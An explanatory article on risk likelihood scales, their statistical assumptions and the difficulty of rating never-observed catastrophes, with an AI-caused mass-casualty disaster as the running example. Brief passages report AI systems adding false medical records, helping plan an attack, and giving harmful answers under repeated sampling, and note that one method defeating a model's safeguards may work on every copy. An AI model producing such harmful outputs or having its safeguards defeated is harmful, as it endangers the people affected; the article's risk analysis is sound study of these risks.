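# Likelihood scales based on frequency and catastrophes that have never happened

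## How likelihood scales work and what counts as a never-observed event

A likelihood scale is a set of ordered categories, such as "rare", "possible" and "almost certain", that an organisation uses to rate how likely a risk is. Companies, councils, armed forces and governments use them. Many scales define their categories by how often the organisation expects the event: several times a year, once every few years, less than once a century. This works well for burst pipes, back injuries and river floods, which recur and leave a record to count, but much less well for a catastrophe that has never happened. When an assessor finds no past cases, the lowest category seems to fit, whether or not the event is improbable. Disasters involving artificial intelligence (AI) are a current example, because developers and governments now have to rate them without such a record.

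### How a risk gets its score

A risk register is an organisation's list of its risks, each with ratings, controls (measures that prevent the event or limit the harm) and a person responsible. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers a whole country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 95 entries, including heatwaves, a national power outage and a nuclear miscalculation abroad. Contractors who build equipment for the US military keep a similar list. Under the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012), they log every hazard with the mishap it could lead to, the risk assessments, the measures against it and the formal decision to accept the remaining risk.

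An entry has to describe an event specific enough to rate. "Flooding" could mean a wet cellar or a flooded city, so the UK government rates a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill.

Someone then picks a likelihood band, which is one step of the scale. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the estimate behind it can come from specialists' judgement, records of the same or similar systems, or detailed models of how an accident unfolds. British departments have drawn on all of these for the national register. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* for an earlier edition describes how they first worked out a percentage and then converted it to a score from 1 to 5.

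The severity level comes from a second scale. The *Risk Rating Matrix* from WSPS, a Canadian workplace-safety body, rates severity from no injury up to death or permanent disability. The top level often has no upper limit. The Department of Defense classifies a mishap as "Catastrophic", its highest category, if it causes at least one death or a loss of at least $10 million, so an accident that kills a thousand people gets the same severity level as one that kills a single person.

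A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood band with a severity level to give each risk a score or colour. WSPS numbers both scales from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers. Scores below 5 are Low, 5 to 11 Moderate, 12 to 19 High, and 20 or above Critical. An injury that keeps someone off work for a while (severity 3), with a 20 to 50% chance of happening in the next year (likelihood 3), scores 9. A fatal accident (severity 5) with a chance below 5% (likelihood 1) scores 5. Both are Moderate. Some other organisations add the numbers. Others do no arithmetic, such as the Department of Defense, which uses a table that assigns High, Serious, Medium or Low to each pairing.

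Risk matrix scores are coarse. Where a matrix has numerical axes, neighbouring bands on each axis typically differ by a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100, as the UK Ministry of Defence points out. This also makes rankings less reliable. The *Risk Rating Matrix* that Dover District Council in England provides for planning events gives multiple deaths a severity of 10 and the lowest likelihood band a score of 1. The product, 10, is in the range that the council labels low and acceptable, while a minor injury that is certain to happen scores 20, which is medium. Whether that order makes sense depends on how improbable the deaths are, which the likelihood band does not show.

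A project can also use the score to set which level of management reviews and accepts each safety issue, so that senior managers see the main dangers without being overwhelmed by minor ones. The Department of Defense requires an authority of the appropriate rank to accept a known risk before a project exposes anyone to it. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree. A catastrophic mishap is Serious in the "Remote" band but Medium in the next band down, "Improbable", where that formal agreement is no longer required. People who know the matrix can see where these thresholds are. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that specialists may choose lower estimates, consciously or not, because a lower apparent risk attracts less scrutiny from management.

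### Bands by rate, by probability and by history

A frequency, or rate, is the expected number of events per unit of time or use. The University of Massachusetts' *Risk Assessment* has a column of rates, in which the band "Possible" means "Once every 2 - 5 years", and separate columns of probabilities and verbal descriptions. Assessors choose whichever column fits the risk best. The columns do not line up neatly. The probabilities do not specify a time period, so "25 to 50%" could refer to a year or to the life of a project. There is also a gap between two of the rate bands, because an event that happens every eighteen months on average is too rare for "1 - 2 x per year" and too common for the band below.

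A probability expresses how likely an event is to happen within a stated period or on a stated occasion, as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. "Rare" on the WSPS scale means a chance of less than 5% in the next year. The UK government's lowest band is below 0.2% over five years, or over two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. A 4% chance every year, which is "Rare" on the WSPS scale, comes to about 18% over five years if the years are independent, and that would put a non-malicious risk in the second-highest British band. Assessors can place an event with no recorded cases in one of these bands because they can reach a percentage without counting past cases. The UK government, for example, gives "disease X", an unknown pathogen, a likelihood of 5 to 25%.

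History-based bands describe what has already happened. MODEC, a company that builds and runs floating oil production vessels, defines "Rare" as "Never heard of in the industry" and the next band up as "Heard of in the industry". The lowest band in Dover District Council's matrix is for an event that has never happened and that there is no reason to expect on this occasion. Every higher band is for events that have happened before, so the matrix has no band for an event that has never happened but that somebody has good reason to expect.

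MIL-STD-882E combines words with numbers. The Department of Defense prefers frequency data where representative data exist and otherwise relies on verbal definitions, such as "Unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for the Remote band. An appendix gives example figures, in which Improbable means a probability below one in a million and Remote means one between one in a million and one in a thousand. Those figures mean little without an exposure, which is the amount of time, use or number of attempts in which the event could happen. A project may count mishaps per flight hour, per missile firing, per mile or per year of service, and one in a million per flight hour is a very different risk from one in a million per year.

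| Scale | Bands defined by | Top band | Lowest band | Period or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts | Rate, probability or description | More than twice a year, or above 75% | Less often than every 5 years, or up to 25% | None given for the probabilities |
| WSPS | Probability | 90% or more | Less than 5% | The next year |
| UK government | Probability | Above 25% | Below 0.2% | Five years; two for malicious acts |
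| MODEC | Mostly history | Will occur in the company and the industry | "Never heard of in the industry" | None given |
| Department of Defense | Description, with example probabilities | 10% or more | Below one in a million | Whatever the project specifies |

None of the lowest bands in the table has a lower limit. The Department of Defense has a further level, "Eliminated", but reserves it for hazards that are no longer present, and training or protective equipment cannot move a mishap there. A single band covers everything between one in a million and impossible.

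### Never observed, one-off and new in kind

When people say that something "has never happened before", they can mean several things, and these call for different treatment. A never-observed event is an event of a defined kind with no recorded occurrence, such as a total failure of Britain's electricity network. That failure could happen more than once, and it would hardly be new in kind, since a cascading voltage surge caused major outages across Spain and Portugal in 2025. The UK government used the lessons from those outages in its own assessment. Whether such a failure counts as having happened before therefore depends on whether the assessor looks only at Britain or at the rest of Europe too.

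A one-off event can happen at most once, or depends on conditions that will not recur. For example, the first test firing of a particular missile can go wrong only once. The Department of Defense uses the term "event risk" for the risk that a hazard poses to one configuration of hardware and software during one test or demonstration. Many similar events may still have occurred before a one-off event. Other missiles have had first firings, and an assessor can count how many of those failed.

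An event is new in kind if its cause or its setting has no close precedent. This is a matter of degree. BSEE, the US regulator of offshore oil and gas, sorts equipment for risk assessment into four categories, from known technology in known conditions to new technology in different or unknown conditions. An event that is new in kind may already have happened, and could happen again. In September 2026, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed a case in which software that transcribes medical appointments reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's record. The technology was new, but the setting, a doctor's appointment, was familiar.

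Each of these properties limits an assessor's evidence in a different way. A never-observed event has no occurrences to count yet, though some may accumulate later. A one-off event will never have a series of occurrences to count, so the assessor has to rely on evidence from similar events. If an event is new in kind, it is doubtful whether evidence from other events applies to it.

### The example scale and the running example

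The worked examples below all use one scale, with bands defined by rate.

| Band | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than once a year |
| 4 | Once in 1 to 3 years |
| 3 | Once in 3 to 10 years |
| 2 | Once in 10 to 100 years |
| 1 | Less than once in 100 years |

Like the real scales, this one has no lower limit on its bottom band, so an event that happens once in 150 years on average and one that happens once in ten million years both belong in band 1. The scale also allows what the UK Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". Suppose a plant has an explosion once in 50 years on average, which is band 2. If an analyst divides this risk by cause into five explosions, each with a frequency of once in 250 years, the register will list five risks in band 1, even though the plant is as dangerous as before.

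The event to rate is a single accident or attack outside war, caused or enabled by an AI system, that kills at least 1,000 people. A system causes the event if its own malfunction or action does the harm, and enables it if it gives attackers substantial help. The AI Incident Database lists a much smaller case, a knife attack in Zürich that seriously injured three five-year-old boys and that the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. Raters would have to judge whether the chatbot made the attack possible, and so "enabled" it, or was merely involved.

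The definition excludes war because AI is already used in it. The American magazine Reason described how militaries rely on AI software for surveillance and targeting in *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026). Deaths in a war accumulate over many separate decisions, so any division of them into single events would be arbitrary.

As of early December 2026, no publicly known event fits the definition, but incident databases are of limited help in confirming this. The AI Incident Database had numbered its entries up to 1697 by late September, but one of its classification schemes records only whether anybody died, not how many. Its editors have classified 100 incidents this way, 8 of which involved deaths. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* identifies incidents that affected more than 1,000 people, but it counts everyone harmed or exposed to risk, most of whom were not killed.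 Some doubt would remain even with better categories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable, including uncertainty about cause and the extent of harm. A better reason to believe that no such event has happened is that people would notice 1,000 deaths in one event, although they might not notice that an AI system had contributed to them.

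Myanmar is the hardest case to classify. In 2017 the country's military killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and burned down villages. Amnesty International's *Time for Meta to pay reparations to Rohingya* (2023) blames Facebook's algorithms for helping to stir up the hatred behind the violence, and the AI Incident Database's *Myanmar public* page lists the company's alleged failure to police hate speech as an incident. The killings fall outside the definition because they were a military campaign spread over weeks and many places, and any effect of a system that ranks posts was indirect. An assessor using a looser definition would start with one recorded event instead of none.

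The running example is a never-observed event under the narrower definition. It is not a one-off, since such a disaster could happen more than once. It is only partly new in kind, because the AI system's role has no precedent but the scale of the harm does. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each killed more than 1,000 people without any help from AI.

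## What a frequency band assumes about an event

An assessor who rates an event as "once per decade" relies on a statistical model, usually without stating it. The model is a Poisson process, in which events of one kind happen independently of one another at a constant average rate, λ. If λ is 0.1 per year, a decade contains one event on average, but a particular decade may contain none, or three.

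### The constant-rate model

To turn a rate into a probability, it is easiest to start with the chance that nothing happens. Divide a period of T years into a large number of short intervals, n of them, so that each has a chance of about λT/n of containing an event. If the intervals are independent, the chance that none of them contains an event is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one event in T years is therefore

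1 − e^(−λT).

At λ = 0.01 per year, or once in 100 years, which is the boundary between bands 1 and 2 on the example scale, the chance of at least one event is 1.0% in one year, 9.5% in ten years and 39% in fifty. For short periods this chance is close to λT, the expected number of events. For longer periods it is lower than λT, because λT includes every event, even when several fall in the same period. Over 100 years the expected number of events is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%.

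The US Geological Survey's *100 year flood* explains that the term means a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so having one last year does not make another less likely this year. People often misread "once in 100 years" to mean that the next event is due a century after the last. Others think the chance is still 1% over the whole century, a mistake that EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* describes. According to Texas State University's *What's a 100-year flood?*, a house in a 100-year flood plain has at least a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage.

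Hydrologists use two different averages. The average recurrence interval is the mean time between events, 1/λ. The return period is the mean number of years until the first year with at least one event, which is one divided by the yearly probability. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier, 2025) shows that the two differ by about half a year for rare events, which hardly matters for a catastrophe. The difference matters more for frequent events. An event that happens once a year on average has a return period of about 1.6 years, because some years contain several events and others contain none.

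The formula gives these probabilities for the example scale:

| Band | Expected frequency | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than once a year | Above 63% | Above 99.995% |
| 4 | Once in 1 to 3 years | 28 to 63% | 96 to 99.995% |
| 3 | Once in 3 to 10 years | 9.5 to 28% | 63 to 96% |
| 2 | Once in 10 to 100 years | 1 to 9.5% | 9.5 to 63% |
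| 1 | Less than once in 100 years | Below 1% | Below 9.5% |

An event at the top of band 1 is not very unlikely over the life of a building or a power station. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) gives the example of a dike that has to last fifty years. If the climate does not change, keeping the chance of a flood over that time to 5% means building for the 975-year flood, and keeping it to 1% means building for the 4,975-year flood, both of which are in band 1.

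### Where a disaster involving AI departs from the model

The running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, departs from the model in several ways.

The model only works for events that people can count. Hydrologists choose a water level that counts as a flood and a rule for deciding when two peaks are separate floods. Counting AI disasters requires similar rules. If one group uses the same AI tool in three deadly attacks in a week, an assessor could count one event or three.

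A rate also needs a unit of exposure. The example scale uses calendar years, which is reasonable for floods because a river is always there. But if the danger from AI comes from people using it, a year with twice as much use has twice the expected number of disasters, even if each use is as safe as before.

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption even for floods. Rootzén and Katz imagine a water level that a river exceeds once in 100 years in the climate of 2015, once in 90 years in the climate of 2065 and once in 70 years in the climate of 2100. AI systems change much faster than the climate. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt risk methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. They argue that the usual calculations of mean time between failures are not enough for AI, because developers keep changing the systems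 through further training and new releases, and because a system may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. The rate of disasters could also fall if safeguards improve faster than dangerous capabilities, and it would stay constant only if these effects happened to cancel out.

It is also doubtful that the events are independent. Millions of people may use copies of the same model, so a method that defeats its safeguards once may work on every copy until the developer fixes the flaw. Attackers may also imitate a successful attack. Dell'Aira and colleagues describe a similar pattern in dry regions, where river floods cluster in wet years. For a given average rate, clustering lowers the chance of at least one event but makes the bad years worse. If disasters happen once a decade on average but always come in pairs, a pair arrives once every 20 years on average. The chance of at least one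 disaster in ten years is then 39%, compared with the 63% the formula gives for independent events at the same average rate.

Assessors usually estimate λ by dividing the number of past events by the exposure, so they need a record from comparable conditions. A century without an AI disaster should not reassure them if capable AI systems have existed for only a few of those years. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that data on past failures may not predict the failures of more capable systems. Lacking a usable record is not itself evidence of a low rate. The New Zealand Government's *Assess the likelihood of risks happening* makes this point to public bodies that have no frequency data for a risk.

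Finally, "once in 100 years" describes a long series of events in a world that stays much the same between them. The first AI disaster would probably change the conditions for the second. Governments might ban the type of system involved, or attackers might learn that the method works. The rate before the first disaster would then be a poor estimate of the rate afterwards. An event that kills everyone, or ends the activity that causes it, can happen only once, so it cannot form a series.

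### Events that can happen only once

An average interval between events has no meaning for an event that can happen at most once. Assessors can instead use a hazard rate, which is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment if it has not happened already. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) compares it to the speed of a moving object, since both can change from one instant to the next. If the hazard rate at time t is h(t), the chance of the event in a very short interval after t is h(t) multiplied by the length of the interval.

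Dell'Aira and colleagues derive a version of the conversion formula for changing rates, which only replaces λT with the rate added up over the whole period (its integral). Three years with hazard rates of 1%, 2% and 5% a year add up to 0.08, so the chance of the event is 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7%.

Some one-off events have a natural occasion, such as the first test firing of a missile, and an assessor can give a probability for that occasion without stating a period. For other events, a probability over a stated period is usually clearer than a rate. Rootzén and Katz recommend this for flood defences, and they would name the years as well as the length of the period. An example is a 5% chance of a flood above a given level between 2015 and 2064. A dike that stands from 2065 to 2114 will face a different risk. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate*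 (2026), on offshore wind farms along the French coast, takes a similar approach. A 1% chance of failure each year gives a wind farm a 74% chance of surviving for 30 years. Since the yearly risk will change with the climate, the study keeps 74% as the target for the whole period and lets the yearly figures vary.

A return period, by contrast, can be misleading when the hazard changes. Rootzén and Katz consider a flood level with a 5% chance of being exceeded in the fifty years from 2015. The expected wait for such a flood is 251 years if the climate trend in their example continues indefinitely and 788 years if the trend stops after the fifty years, but the risk to a dike that stands for those fifty years is the same in both cases. *Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) points out that the return period can even be infinite for an event that will probably happen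 soon. If an event has a 60% chance of happening within twenty years and otherwise never happens, the 40% chance of waiting forever makes the average wait infinite. An assessor who relied on that average would choose band 1.

People disagree about whether a single event has a probability at all, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

### A hazard that doubles every year

A rising hazard can stay in the lowest band for years and then leave it quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard rate of an AI disaster is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year after that.

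| Year | Hazard rate (per year) | Equivalent frequency | Band | Chance of the event by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Once in 1,000 years | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | Once in 125 years | 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | Once in 63 years | 2 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 6.4% | Once in 16 years | 2 | 12% |
| 8 | 12.8% | Once in 8 years | 3 | 23% |
| 9 | 25.6% | Once in 4 years | 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 51.2% | Once in 2 years | 4 | 64% |

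In the fourth year the hazard is eight times what it was in the first, but there is a 98.5% chance that all four years pass without a disaster. If the hazard had stayed at 0.1%, that chance would be 99.6%, so four years without a disaster would hardly help an assessor tell a doubling hazard from a constant one. Both would also still be in band 1. An assessor who assumed that the hazard would stay at its fourth-year level would put the chance of a disaster in the next six years at 4.7%, but if the hazard keeps doubling each year, the chance is 63.5%.

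The result depends on treating the percentages as hazard rates. If they are instead the probabilities of the event in each year, the ten-year figure is 72%. The two readings are almost the same for small percentages, but a hazard rate of 51.2% a year gives only a 40% chance of the event in that year.

The time horizon also changes the rating. Over the first five years, the average hazard rate is once in 161 years, which is band 1. Over ten years, it is once in 9.8 years, just inside band 3. New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* advises organisations to match the horizon to the usual life cycle of their information systems, such as five years. A five-year horizon suits a risk to the system itself, but it would leave out most of the danger from a hazard that rises like this one.

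### Probabilities printed beside rates

The University of Massachusetts scale lists both probabilities and rates, which can match only over a particular period, but it does not state that period. Converting the rates to probabilities shows whether any period would make the two columns agree.

| Band | Printed rate | Printed probability | Rate converted over one year | Rate converted over five years |
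|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain or almost certain | More than twice a year | Above 75% | Above 86% | Above 99.995% |
| Likely | 1 to 2 times a year | 50 to 75% | 63 to 86% | 99.3 to 99.995% |
| Possible | Once every 2 to 5 years | 25 to 50% | 18 to 39% | 63 to 92% |
| Unlikely | Less often than every 5 years | Up to 25% | Below 18% | Below 63% |

Over one year the columns roughly agree, except near the edges of the bands. An event that happens once in four and a half years is "Possible" by its rate, but its 20% chance in a year makes it "Unlikely". The columns would match for the lower two bands over a period of about 17 months, and for the upper two over about eight months, so no single period fits all four. Over five years, a plausible length for a strategic plan, the disagreement is much larger. An event with a rate of once in six years is "Unlikely" by that rate, but it has a 57% chance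 of happening during the plan, which makes it "Likely", two bands higher.

The lowest band also has a very high upper limit, once in five years. On the example scale, it would cover all of bands 1 and 2 and most of band 3. A type of AI disaster that killed 1,000 people each time and happened every six years on average would therefore get the lowest likelihood rating, which the university describes as "not expected to occur".

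### Per attempt, per model, per company or industry-wide

A likelihood needs a scope as well as a period. The UK Ministry of Defence states one of its example likelihood bands "per year on one site". It warns that two systems with the same rating may not be comparable if one is used more or exposes more people.

An AI model can be used far more often in ordinary service than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while companies' models process billions a day. If query i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is one minus the product of the (1 − pᵢ) terms, so very small chances can add up to near certainty. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give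 the example of a one-in-a-million chance per query and a million queries a day. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. They round the chance of at least one that day to 100%, but it is 63%, the same as for a 100-year flood over 100 years.

Their experiment shows how much repetition matters. They put 313 harmful requests to several language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When they took one answer to each request, always choosing the model's most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, choosing words with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A harmful answer is far less serious than a disaster that kills 1,000 people, but repeated use raises the chance of either.

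Suppose, again only for illustration, that one in 100,000 serious attempts to misuse an AI model leads to such a disaster, and that each model receives 200 such attempts a year. The rate for one model is 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years, which is band 1. A company with ten such models has a rate of once in 50 years, which is band 2. Twenty such companies together have a rate of once in two and a half years, which is band 4. The probability per attempt does not belong on the scale, because the scale is in years, but an assessor who overlooked this might put "one in 100,000" in band 1. All twenty companies could correctly enter band 2 in their risk registers, and none of the registers would show the band 4 risk to the public.

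Adding the rates gives the right expected number of disasters even if the models share weaknesses, although the disasters would then cluster, which lowers the chance of at least one in a given year. The total would be too high if two companies counted the same disaster, for example because the attackers used both companies' models. The rate for a single model is also easy to misread, because few models stay in service for long. If a developer withdraws a model after eighteen months, "once in 500 years" means a 0.3% chance of a disaster during its service.

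The right scope depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk that model adds, while a government planning hospital capacity needs the industry-wide figure. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to record both the period, such as one or five years, and the scope, which can range from a single build of a model to a whole product line. But the reference examples in their own likelihood scale mix units. The examples for one band include a coin landing heads 20 times in a row, which is a chance per attempt, and lightning striking a random person, which is a chance per year.

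## Whether a one-off event can have a probability

A claim such as "there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years" is not based on a count of past disasters. Some probability theorists hold that such a number has no mathematical meaning for an event that can happen only once. Others accept it as a statement of someone's confidence, but this does not settle how to arrive at the number or who should trust it.

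### Frequencies and degrees of belief

On the frequency view, a probability belongs to a long series of similar events. The mathematician Richard von Mises, in his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, started with an endless sequence of observations, such as throws of a die. The share of sixes must approach a fixed value as the sequence gets longer. It must also approach the same value among throws selected by a rule that uses only earlier results, so no gambling system can work. If the sequence meets both conditions, the fixed value is the probability of a six in that sequence.

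Von Mises held that a single event, such as one throw or one man's death, has no probability of its own. He would speak of the probability of dying at 40 only for a large group of healthy 40-year-old men. He refused to apply the theory to whether Napoleon existed, because that question belongs to no series of repeated observations. He accepted that people use "probable" more loosely in conversation, as they do "energy", but kept that use out of the mathematics.

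A catastrophe that can happen only once therefore has no probability on this view. The running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, could happen repeatedly, but it may still lack a probability, because AI systems and their safeguards change so fast that the share of years with a disaster might never settle at a fixed value.

On the degree-of-belief view, a probability measures how confident a person is that an event will happen, and the event doesn't have to be repeatable. The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed measuring confidence by the odds a person would accept on a bet. Someone who thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens has a degree of belief of 0.3. These prices have to be consistent. If the same person would also pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event does not happen, the two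 tickets cost $1.10 and pay exactly $1 whatever happens, a certain loss of 10 cents. Ramsey derived the ordinary laws of probability from a set of rules for consistent choice. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, started from the fact that everyone makes conjectures in everyday life and acts on how probable they seem.

Bets are an awkward way to measure belief about catastrophes. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and a person who expects to need money after a disaster may overpay for a bet that one will happen. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, suggest a comparison that avoids both problems. Someone blindfolded draws a coupon from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. If a person is equally confident that the number will be 632 or lower and that a certain horse will win tomorrow,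 their probability that the horse will win is 0.632.

Consistency alone does not determine what the number should be. One assessor can put the chance of an AI disaster in the next decade at 40% and another at one in a million without either contradicting themselves.

### The reference class problem

Assessors usually narrow the range by looking at similar past cases. The set of cases they treat as comparable is called a reference class, and there is often more than one to choose from. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn gave an example. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but an English patient with tuberculosis would have reason to avoid Madeira based on the first and to move there based on the second.

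Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. English people with tuberculosis would be a better class than either of Venn's, if enough of them had gone to Madeira. But each added detail leaves fewer cases, and a full description of the patient would fit only one person. Assessors may also disagree about when the statistics stop being reliable.

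Choosing which group's statistics to use is a different problem from whether a single event can have a probability, though the two are easily confused. The philosopher C. D. Broad separated them in a 1937 review of von Mises's work. A Mr Smith who turned 40 in 1937 belongs to the groups of English men, English people and Europeans, and the survival statistics differ for each group. Von Mises used this to argue against giving Mr Smith a probability of surviving the year. Broad objected that it bears instead on why anyone should prefer one group's statistics to another's.

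Treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not remove the need to choose a reference class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, except versions that give no guidance on what to believe. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) asks which objective considerations should constrain a person's degree of belief. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case. A car insurer can compare its predictions with thousands of claims and change its classes if they perform badly. Someone assessing the risk of an AI disaster cannot do this, because they have only one world to predict. The possible classes include accidents with new industrial technologies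 and attacks by groups that want mass casualties, and these can lead to very different base rates.

### A probability distribution over an unknown frequency

Kaplan and Garrick, two American risk consultants, thought both schools were right but were using one word for two ideas. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. An analyst can then state a probability for each possible value of an unknown frequency.

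Their example is a turbine at a particular power plant that sometimes shuts down unexpectedly. The frequency is the average number of shutdowns there would be each year if the plant could run for millions of years. Nobody knows that figure, so the analyst spreads probability over the values it might have. The analyst starts with general engineering knowledge and the record of similar plants, then uses Bayes' theorem to adjust these probabilities for the plant's own record, giving more weight to the frequencies that made that record more likely.

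The same format works for the running example. In this table, an assessor considers three possible rates. The probabilities are invented.

| Possible rate | Band | Assessor's probability for this rate | Chance of a disaster in ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 1 | 60% | 1% |
| Once in 50 years | 2 | 30% | 18% |
| Once in 5 years | 3 | 10% | 86% |

The assessor considers a rate in band 1 most likely and is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than once in 50 years. The chance of a disaster in ten years, averaged over the three rates, is 15%, while a constant rate in band 1 gives at most 9.5%. More than half of the 15% comes from the rate that the assessor considers least likely, which would be left out if the assessor entered only the most likely band in a risk register.

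An event that cannot repeat has a frequency only in a thought experiment. Kaplan and Garrick ask the analyst to imagine taking the same course of action many times and counting how often each outcome follows. The count depends on what differs between the imagined trials. If nothing differs, and the world contains no pure chance, the event happens in every trial or in none. If some details differ, the analyst has to choose which ones, which brings back the reference class problem.

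The format is still useful for one-off events, because it shows how far new evidence could move an estimate. Suppose two engineers each give a new missile a 10% chance of failing on its first test firing. The first thinks that missiles of this design fail at random one time in ten. The second thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes every missile fail, and that otherwise none will. If the test succeeds, the first engineer still gives the next missile a 10% chance of failing, while the second is certain that it will work.

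### Estimates that cannot convince a sceptic

Someone can accept that a one-off event has a probability, in the sense of a degree of belief, and still deny that a government should act on anybody's estimate of it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor take this position on human extinction caused by AI. They object to using such forecasts in public policy, but have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events or to companies using the forecasts.

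Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose number supports a policy that limits freedom, such as restricting the open release of AI models, therefore owes the public a justification. They see only three ways to justify a forecast, and reject all three for AI extinction.

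An inductive estimate relies on past cases. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has defended this method even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent in 2015, but it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. Past events such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution give no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

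A deductive estimate relies on a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and governance.

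That leaves subjective estimates, which vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, was 0.38%. If the yearly risk is constant, 12% is equivalent to about once in 600 years and 0.38% to about once in 20,000 years. Both would fall in band 1 of the example scale, which would hide the disagreement.

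Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show whom to trust either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of getting the better score. Under the Brier score, another standard measure, each would have to make about a trillion.

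Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck in how the questions turn out outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. Under the logarithmic score, about 100,000 shared questions are enough, or about 1,000 if every event has a true chance below 1%. Scoring people on related rare events can therefore expose a habit of saying 1% when the truth is much lower. This becomes impractical for smaller probabilities, because catching someone who never goes below one in a million would take about ten million questions on events at least that rare. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that such scores don't show whether skill on those questions carries over to AI. They are more hopeful about forecasts of AI's economic effects and of its performance on specific tests, because people can check these within a few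 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker against an estimate for the running example, because some industrial accidents and terrorist attacks have killed more than 1,000 people, and some of the ways AI could contribute to another such event involve familiar steps. They themselves treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree.

### A record that fits rival models

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (February 2026) accepts the degree-of-belief view and even considers a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. It defines a "canonical" probability as one on which all reasonable scientific frameworks agree, given the evidence. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth is canonical because routine observations of its orbit move everyone's estimates towards the same figure. The essay argues that the chance of an unprecedented AI catastrophe is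 not canonical.

The argument uses Bayes' theorem in odds form. The odds between two models after seeing some evidence equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one model divided by its probability under the other. If a model that ends in catastrophe and a model that ends well both predict an uneventful record so far, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

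The effect can be small. In the earlier example of a hazard that doubled every year, the likelihood ratio between that hazard and a constant one is 0.99 after four years without a disaster. Someone who was 90% sure of the doubling hazard at the start would be 89.9% sure after those four years, and someone who was 10% sure would be 9.9% sure.

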